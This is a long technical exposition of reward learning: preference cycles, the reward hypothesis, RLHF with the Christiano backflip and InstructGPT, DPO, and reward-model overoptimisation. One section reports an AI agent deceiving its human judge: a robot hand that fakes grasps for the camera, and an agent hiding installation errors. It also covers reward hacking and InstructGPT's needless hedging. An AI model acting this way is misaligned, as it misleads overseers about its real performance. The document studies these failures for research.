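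Counting every win equally is a serious weakness. Suppose treatment M has mild side effects but kills 10% of patients, while treatment N has severe side effects and kills nobody. If both shrink the tumour equally, M wins 90% of the comparisons and the algorithm prefers it. With enough simulated pairs, it would prefer M at any death rate below 50%. Under the earlier reward, with a 5-point penalty for the severe side effects, N would be the better treatment if M killed more than one patient in twelve.

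Placing death below every other outcome therefore does not make an agent careful about the risk of death. The problem probably did little harm in the experiment, because high toxicity and large tumours are also what kill the simulated patients. It could matter more with a drug that is mild for most people but occasionally fatal.

### When no policy is best

The same idea can rank whole policies. One policy is better than another if its trajectories win more often than they lose. Buffet and colleagues call this criterion popular but note that it can lead to cycles.

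Suppose doctors agree on a ranking of six outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and three treatments lead to them with these probabilities:

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 6 (40%), 3 (50%), 1 (10%) |
| B | 5 (60%), 2 (40%) |
| C | 4 (100%) |

Treatment A beats B if A leads to outcome 6, or if A leads to 3 and B leads to 2, so A beats B with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. B beats C whenever B leads to 5, which also happens 60% of the time. C beats A unless A leads to 6, so C wins 60% of the time too. Whichever treatment a hospital chooses, another beats it 60% of the time, even though nobody disagrees about the outcomes.

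In their theory, Fürnkranz and colleagues avoid cycles with a stricter criterion called stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to reach that outcome or a better one. This criterion often leaves two policies unranked. Neither M nor N dominates the other, since M is more likely to lead to mild side effects and N is more likely to keep the patient alive. None of A, B and C dominates another either.

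Gilbert and co-authors allowed mixtures of policies, which guarantees that a solution exists. Suppose the hospital picks A, B or C at random for each patient, with equal probability. Against A, this mixture wins 50% of the time when the hospital picks A, 40% when it picks B and 60% when it picks C, which averages 50%. By symmetry, the result is the same against B and C, so no treatment beats the mixture.

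The general method treats the choice as a game. Two players each choose a policy, the policies run once each, and the player with the better trajectory wins a point from the other. If Mᵢⱼ is the probability that policy i beats policy j minus the probability that it loses, the first player looks for the mixing probabilities p that achieve

max_p min_q Σ pᵢ qⱼ Mᵢⱼ,

where q is the other player's mixture. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage at equilibrium, and the equilibrium mixture loses to nothing on average.

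The weights can differ. If A beat B only 55% of the time and the other figures stayed at 60%, the equilibrium would be 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. Buffet and colleagues report that Gilbert's group later developed an algorithm that finds such a mixture by trial and error, without a model of the environment. Other researchers have resolved cycles with criteria from social choice theory, the study of voting rules.

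Rémi Munos, Gokul Swamy and other researchers have since applied the equilibrium idea to learning from human feedback, including for language models. People's choices between answers can also form cycles, for instance when raters care about different things. Because the two players have the same options, a program can train one policy against itself, rewarding each answer by how many of the policy's other answers it beats.

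An equilibrium has the same problem as counting wins. If outcome 1 is death, the equal mixture kills one patient in thirty, while treatment C kills nobody and always leads to the third-best outcome.

Another approach keeps numerical rewards but uses a separate one for each goal. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) developed an algorithm for clinical trial data that finds every action not dominated by another, which leaves the final trade-off to whoever chooses among them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate reward for each of several human values, then a set of weights for each person. The paper tests it on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's. The method can represent people who disagree, but each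 person's weights still combine the values into a single number.

### Whether a single reward has to exist

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. This is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for it to hold. The preferences concern histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and gambles between histories. They must meet five conditions:

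| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two gambles or is indifferent between them | Having no view on whether less toxicity or a smaller tumour is better |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not form cycles | Ranking A, B and C by counting wins |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options does not change which is better | Taking the safer option, but switching when both options carry the same added risk |
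| Continuity | If one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one | Refusing any risk of death to avoid side effects |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Caring about the highest toxicity instead of the total |

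The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that a number u can represent the value of each whole history, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The fifth makes it possible to build that number from a reward for each step. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The discount factor γ may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and that it is then unique up to scale.

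The toxicity rule in the cancer task breaks the fifth condition. Suppose toxicity reaches 2 in the first month. If toxicity in the remaining months would peak at 1 in one course of treatment and 1.5 in another, the difference doesn't affect the overall peak, so γ for the first month has to be 0. If it would peak at 2.5 and 3, the overall peaks differ by the same amount, so γ has to be 1. No reward can satisfy both requirements unless the observations include the highest toxicity so far.

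Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the current step) can express. They found such tasks whether they specified a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

In a medical version of one of their examples, a patient takes one of two drugs, P or Q, in each of two months. Any sequence is acceptable except QQ, and the state does not record which drug the patient took first. For PP and QP to have equal returns, P and Q must give the same reward in the first month. For PP and PQ to have equal returns, the two drugs must also give the same reward in the second month. QQ then has the same return as the acceptable sequences. A designer could rank QQ last by subtracting a point for each use of Q, but the agent would then always choose PP.

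Adding the first drug to the state would solve this, as it would for peak toxicity. But it is hard to know what to add, and recording everything in the state makes learning much harder. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives general conditions, rather than individual counterexamples, for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

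### The price of a death

If someone would accept severe side effects to avoid any risk of death, however small, no finite reward values can describe their preferences, even if the state includes more information. Suppose mild side effects have value 0, severe side effects −1 and death −D. A treatment with mild side effects and a probability q of death is then as good as one that always has severe side effects when q = 1/D. This break-even risk is 1.7% if D = 60 and one in a million if D = 1,000,000. Every finite D implies such a break-even risk, but this person would choose severe side effects at any q above 0.

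Setting D to infinity does not work either. Every treatment in the cancer simulation carries some risk of death, so all of them would have a value of minus infinity, and an agent would rate a 1% risk the same as a 50% risk. The designer could instead tell the agent to minimise the risk of death first and consider side effects only to break ties. That rule is consistent, but two treatments almost never have exactly the same death rate, so side effects would almost never affect the choice.

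A common reply is that every treatment policy already implies how much worse death is than side effects. If a hospital uses a gentler drug that causes one extra death per 100,000 patients, but rejects another that causes one per 1,000, it acts as if a death were between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as the side effects these drugs avoid. The win-counting algorithm ranks M above N at any death rate below 50%, which implies that death is only twice as bad as severe side effects.

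There is also an argument for weighing deaths against side effects consistently. Suppose one ward accepts an extra death to spare 1,000 patients severe side effects, while another refuses a treatment that would spare 100,000 patients but cause one extra death. If the first ward stopped its treatment and the second began the one it had refused, total deaths would stay the same and 99,000 more patients would avoid severe side effects.

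This argument is strong when the patients are interchangeable and one institution decides for all of them. It is weaker when patients decide for themselves, because one may accept a risk that another would refuse, and a single weight on that risk could not be right for both. The argument also doesn't help a designer who has to write a reward before there is any policy to infer the weight from. But the designer need not invent the number, because asking people to choose between options with stated risks would narrow it down, as with car crashes.

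## A simulated backflip learned from human comparisons

In the cancer simulation, a program judged which course of treatment had gone better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to make this kind of comparison and turned their answers into a numerical reward. One task was to get Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, to do a backflip. Demonstrating a backflip with such a body and writing a reward for one are both hard, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

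According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Hopper learned the flip from about 900 answers, which took one person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. Among other things, it multiplied the backward roll by a factor that grew with the robot's height. This reward also produced a backflip, but the team found it much less elegant.

### From a click to a reward

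Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulator and adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that a neural network, the reward model, predicts for each step.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

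To connect clips with rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Boltzmann choice model, with the summed reward of a clip as its value. If r̂ is the predicted reward, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the sums over the steps of each clip. The program then looks for the network that minimises

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)],

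where the outer sum runs over all the answers. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person picked clip 1, (0, 1) if they picked clip 2 and (½, ½) for a tie. The program discards "can't tell" answers.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The model then predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / 22.8, or 88%. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13, and the network hardly changes. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.12 = 2.13, and training lowers the predicted rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. It's impossible to tell from one answer which moment in a clip led to the choice, but over many answers, the network learns to predict higher rewards for the steps that recur in the clips people choose.

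People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Without this assumption, an answer that contradicts a 10-point difference would have a loss of 10. With it, the loss is about 3, so a single mistake has less influence.

They also trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of the answers. The agent's reward was the average of their predictions. To choose which pairs to show the person, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions of the winner differed most.

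Both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both sums equally and doesn't affect the choice the formula predicts. (Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons reveal almost everything about the reward relies on also comparing clips of different lengths.) Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why this matters with a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 higher everywhere, each step gives a reward of 1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

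Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episode endings that depended on the agent's behavior, so the agent could not gain by finishing early or late. They then shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. Removing these endings also made the test stricter, because ending an episode whenever a robot falls reveals that falling matters.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do without a separate reward model. Their agent learns action values Q directly from recorded behaviour and comparisons, and the program works out the implied reward as

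r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

The unknown constant is a problem here too, because the values can keep rising without changing the predicted choices. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty for large implied rewards. On benchmarks with human comparisons, their method performed about as well as methods with elaborate reward models, and its results varied less between runs.

### What the agents learned

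| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: backflips | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot: move forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Enduro, a racing game: stay level with other cars | About 1,300 | Did so for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly close to training on the true reward |
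| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good on some games, poor on others |

The person judging the backflip saw about 45 minutes of clips, while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. If the person had supplied the reward directly, they would have had to watch all 70 hours.

Contractors gave most of the answers for the standard tasks, taking three to five seconds per answer and 30 minutes to five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to reward, which is a form of shaping.

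On the Ant robot task, people's answers worked better than the simulated judge's. The instructions had told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. The instructions for Hopper's standard task were just as specific, telling contractors to prefer the robot whose centre moved to the right and to break ties by height. So in these tests, someone who knew the goal had already put it into words, and the contractors applied it in their comparisons. The backflip is closer to the problem of a designer with no reward function, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it.

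Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or came close to training on the game score in BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it in Space Invaders and Breakout. With human answers, the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the usual algorithm struggles because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) calls its play superhuman. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

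Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers much further would save little money. That conclusion holds when anyone can judge the clips in a few seconds, but answers from an expert who has to study each option would cost far more.

### Why the questions have to continue

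When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley endlessly. An untrained player loses most rallies, so early clips probably show it losing many points and winning few.

Leike and colleagues explain that an agent which keeps exploring reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback. The reward model's predictions may be too high there. Because the agent seeks high predicted reward, it tends to find these errors and repeat whatever produces them, which is a form of overoptimisation. If people keep comparing new clips, someone soon sees the endless volley and can prefer a clip in which a player scores.

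The researchers also tried having the judge score clips instead of comparing them. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better on Atari. Clips were more useful than single frames, since people needed time to understand a situation before they could judge it.

A designer who has only a fixed set of recordings cannot ask further questions about new behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by choosing the most informative pairs from the recordings and adjusting the discount factor on a schedule to limit overoptimisation.

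### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Continuing to ask questions doesn't help if the person can't see what happened. In another experiment that OpenAI describes, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, which solved this particular problem.

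Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. Their judge sees an observation o, forms a belief B(s|o) about which sequence of events s produced it, and judges by the return they expect under that belief. The standard method assumes that the judge saw everything. If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, it therefore learns

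G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o) G(s′),

where o is what the judge sees when s happens, G is the true return and the sum runs over everything the judge thinks might have happened.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10, anything else is worth 0, and a hand hovering in front of the object looks exactly like a real grasp. The judge gives a 90% probability that such a picture shows a real grasp, so both receive a learned return of 9. If 40% of real attempts visibly fail, trying to grasp earns 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 on average, while hovering always earns 9. The true average values are 6 for trying to grasp and 0 for hovering. Hovering would still earn more if the judge were more suspicious. At a probability of 50%, it earns 5 and trying to grasp earns 3.

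Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it has a higher learned return than the truly best policy and the judge overestimates its return by more, on average, than the best policy's. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it covers a hand that found the right camera angle by trial and error.

The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when an agent accepts a lower true return so that the judge underestimates its performance less. In one of their examples, an agent installs a software package, and by default a successful installation prints nothing. If the person too readily assumes that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to print a long log that the person would rather not see. In a companion example, the person is too trusting, and the agent learns to hide error messages from a failed installation.

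Lang and colleagues proved that these two problems cover every such failure when observations are deterministic and the truly optimal policy does not maximise the learned return. Under those conditions, a policy that maximises the learned return but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly optimal policy.

One response is to include the judge's beliefs in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge on four versions of the software examples. The method given the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three versions, and the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the judge's answers did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so comparisons reveal only the average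 value of the two cases.

In practice, the designer would also have to find out what each judge believes. If no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. But showing the judges more is often simpler, as OpenAI did with the white lines.

### Whether people add up rewards

Even a judge who sees everything may not compare clips by their summed rewards. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the first clip has the higher sum, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

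Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. In a task without chance or discounting,

regret = V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the best return achievable from a state. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

In the grid world where each step has a reward of −1, two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the second, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.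 Both models assign each clip a single number, so neither can represent the preference cycles from the cancer case.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of each decision and ignores luck. If a lottery ticket is a bad buy, buying one has positive regret even if it wins. Judges who compare by regret can therefore reveal whether a gamble is worth taking, even if they never make mistakes. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of yielding −10 or a prize, and the alternative is a certain 0. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above 0 and 0 above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A judge who compares by regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and rejects it if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine the optimal policies, while comparisons by summed reward sometimes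 do not.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. In the instructions, the van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road, each coin adds $1, and each roadblock costs $1. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

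They tested each model on answers it had not been fitted to, using the loss from Christiano and colleagues' method. Guessing had a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 50%. The summed reward model had a loss of 0.62 (54%) and the regret model 0.57 (57%). Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss comes from ties, for which no model can have a loss below 0.69.

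With between 18 and about 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. However, Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which without them performed worse than random driving.

Regret is harder to use because the program needs V\* for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated it from a set of policies computed in advance, which is manageable on a small grid. Their model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

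*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyzes what happens when people judge by regret but the designer fits a reward function as if they judged by summed rewards. The learned reward is then the negative of each step's regret, up to a constant. In a deterministic task, that equals r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), which is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential. The mistake is therefore harmless if the constant is right, but if it is too high, the best action in every state earns a positive reward, and an agent may keep collecting that reward instead of ending the task.

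### Asking people to fit the model

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. This nudges people towards judging a clip by its summed reward. A contractor who followed the instructions strictly would prefer the clip of the car that hasn't hit the wall yet.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested such nudges systematically. They tried three ways to make people's answers fit a chosen model without changing what they want:

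- When they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, people followed the corresponding model closely. This is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the true reward.
- Training people to apply one of the models also worked well. However, when people had to apply their training to a new task, it failed to make their answers fit one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.
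- Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant for some models and settings but not others.

A designer can therefore choose a model that is convenient to compute and then encourage people to follow it. But people asked specifically about summed reward may leave out what worries them, such as the approaching wall. The issue has mattered less for chat assistants so far, because most training treats a whole reply as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the models.

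### More information from each answer

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 900 answers carry at most 900 bits. Such a choice also can't show that both clips are bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) instead ask people to rate one trajectory at a time, for instance as bad, neutral or good. With five possible ratings, each answer can carry up to 2.3 bits.

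The method takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return and compares these ranks with the ratings. Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Exact ranks jump when two returns change order, so the method uses a smooth approximation that it can optimise. If people rate without error and the true reward is among the candidates, the rewards with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that give every trajectory a higher return than all lower-rated ones.

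Real ratings are less consistent because people's standards shift as the agent improves. Kharyal and colleagues therefore let the classes change during training, starting with several for poor attempts and later using a single "low quality" class. In a user study with two robot tasks, their method did better than an earlier rating-based one, although participants differed considerably. Participants also reported a low mental workload. Choosing from a few broad classes is easier than giving an exact score, so these results are compatible with Christiano and colleagues' finding that people compare more consistently than they score.

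Another way to learn more from people is to combine different kinds of feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer one reward R from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R).

Each factor is a separate model of how people produce that kind of feedback, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each kind should count. For stops, the model assumes that a person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes add up. If each action is 2 points worse than the best one, a typical setting might give a 1 − e^(−0.2) = 18% chance of a stop at the first step and 1 − e^(−0.6) = 45% at the third, if nobody has stopped the agent earlier. Stops in this model depend on regret, while comparisons still depend on summed reward. In tests with simulated feedback, the combination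 did better than any single type, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

A designer can also ask better questions. Christiano and colleagues called their disagreement rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the pair with the highest expected information gain,

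H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward model),

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is overall, and the second how unpredictable it would still be if we knew which reward model was right.

The two rules can choose different questions. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. For one pair of clips, one model gives the left clip a 30% chance of winning and the other gives it 70%. For another pair, the chances are 0% and 30%. The models disagree about the likely winner only in the 30/70 pair, so the disagreement rule picks that pair. But the expected information gain is 0.12 bits for the 30/70 pair and 0.17 bits for the 0/30 pair, where a win for the left clip would rule out one of the models.

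Computing the gain requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead train one network and track uncertainty about its parameters along a few directions, which lets them generate as many variants as they need with little computation. Their method ran much faster than the alternatives without needing more answers, and the policies trained on its rewards were about as good. *UBP2* (2026) also uses uncertainty to decide where the agent should explore, so the agent can learn without recordings or pretrained models.

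*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that starts from demonstrations and asks only about what the demonstrations left unclear. In the paper's example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully avoids a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A standard method would treat this carelessness as evidence of what the person wants, and would waste its first questions correcting the mistake.

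Merker and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts over on the distance to people, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows two trajectories that differ in their distance to people and tells the person to focus on that difference. In simulations with few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% over standard question selection. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

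The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly decides that the person was careless about a feature, it wastes only a few questions. Wrongly deciding that a feature is irrelevant is harder to undo, because the robot then tells people to ignore that feature and interprets their answers as if they had, so no answer can correct the mistake.

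## Chat assistants trained on human ratings

The designer of a chat assistant doesn't even have a good list of things to measure, whereas a designer who wants a robot to do a backflip can at least measure things like height and rotation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program can check that the story mentions a bear and a seal, but nobody has a formula for whether the story is good. The next user may want a summary of a report, in which made-up details would be a fault, though they improve a story.

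Tasks that a program can grade are a poor substitute for human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which had learned from human ratings, to those of the FLAN model 78% of the time and to those of the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which a program can grade, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

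### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different goal from following instructions. To turn it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used three stages that researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors, the labellers, wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
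2. **Ranked answers.** For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers gives 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done for clips of robots.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage answered 31,000 prompts, and a standard algorithm, PPO, adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

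The third stage maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model, π the policy in training and π_ref the model from the first stage. Here β is the strength of a penalty, not a measure of how reliably people choose. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted, in units called nats. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model and may misjudge very different ones.

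Training on this objective alone made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added γ times the average log probability of text from GPT-3's original training data to the objective, which reversed most of the decline.

The largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 both have 175 billion parameters, and labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

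New labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But it sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, which led the reward model to score hedging highly.

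### The reward implied by a trained policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the InstructGPT objective without the γ term. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

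r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the average for prompt x becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. The best policy therefore determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

That term cancels when someone compares two answers to the same prompt. The Boltzmann choice model (with its own reliability parameter set to 1) then predicts that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

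1 / (1 + exp(h(y₂) − h(y₁))), where h(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

DPO adjusts π directly to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each adjustment makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is largest for pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Because the comparisons do not determine Z(x), the implied reward cannot be used to compare answers to different prompts.

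The formula also shows how strongly training can exaggerate a preference. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An assistant that started by giving both answers equally often will almost never give B, even though people preferred B 27% of the time.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

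Training against a reward model can eventually lower the quality of answers while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

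One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, the figure Gao and colleagues used. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are now constants fitted to the data. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. The score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and is back to zero at d = 10, where all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5, so these values exaggerate how far anyone would go with this method. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt and then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000, which corresponds to d = 3.2.

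For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Like early stopping, the KL penalty kept the policy from drifting as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

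DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

An imperfect proxy does not have to produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. It ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the best of more answers cannot make the result worse on average. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if the error is random noise unrelated to quality, and both follow a normal distribution, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. If quality and noise vary equally, true quality rises half as much as the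 score. Since the measured gold score fell, the errors of actual reward models must violate at least one of these assumptions.

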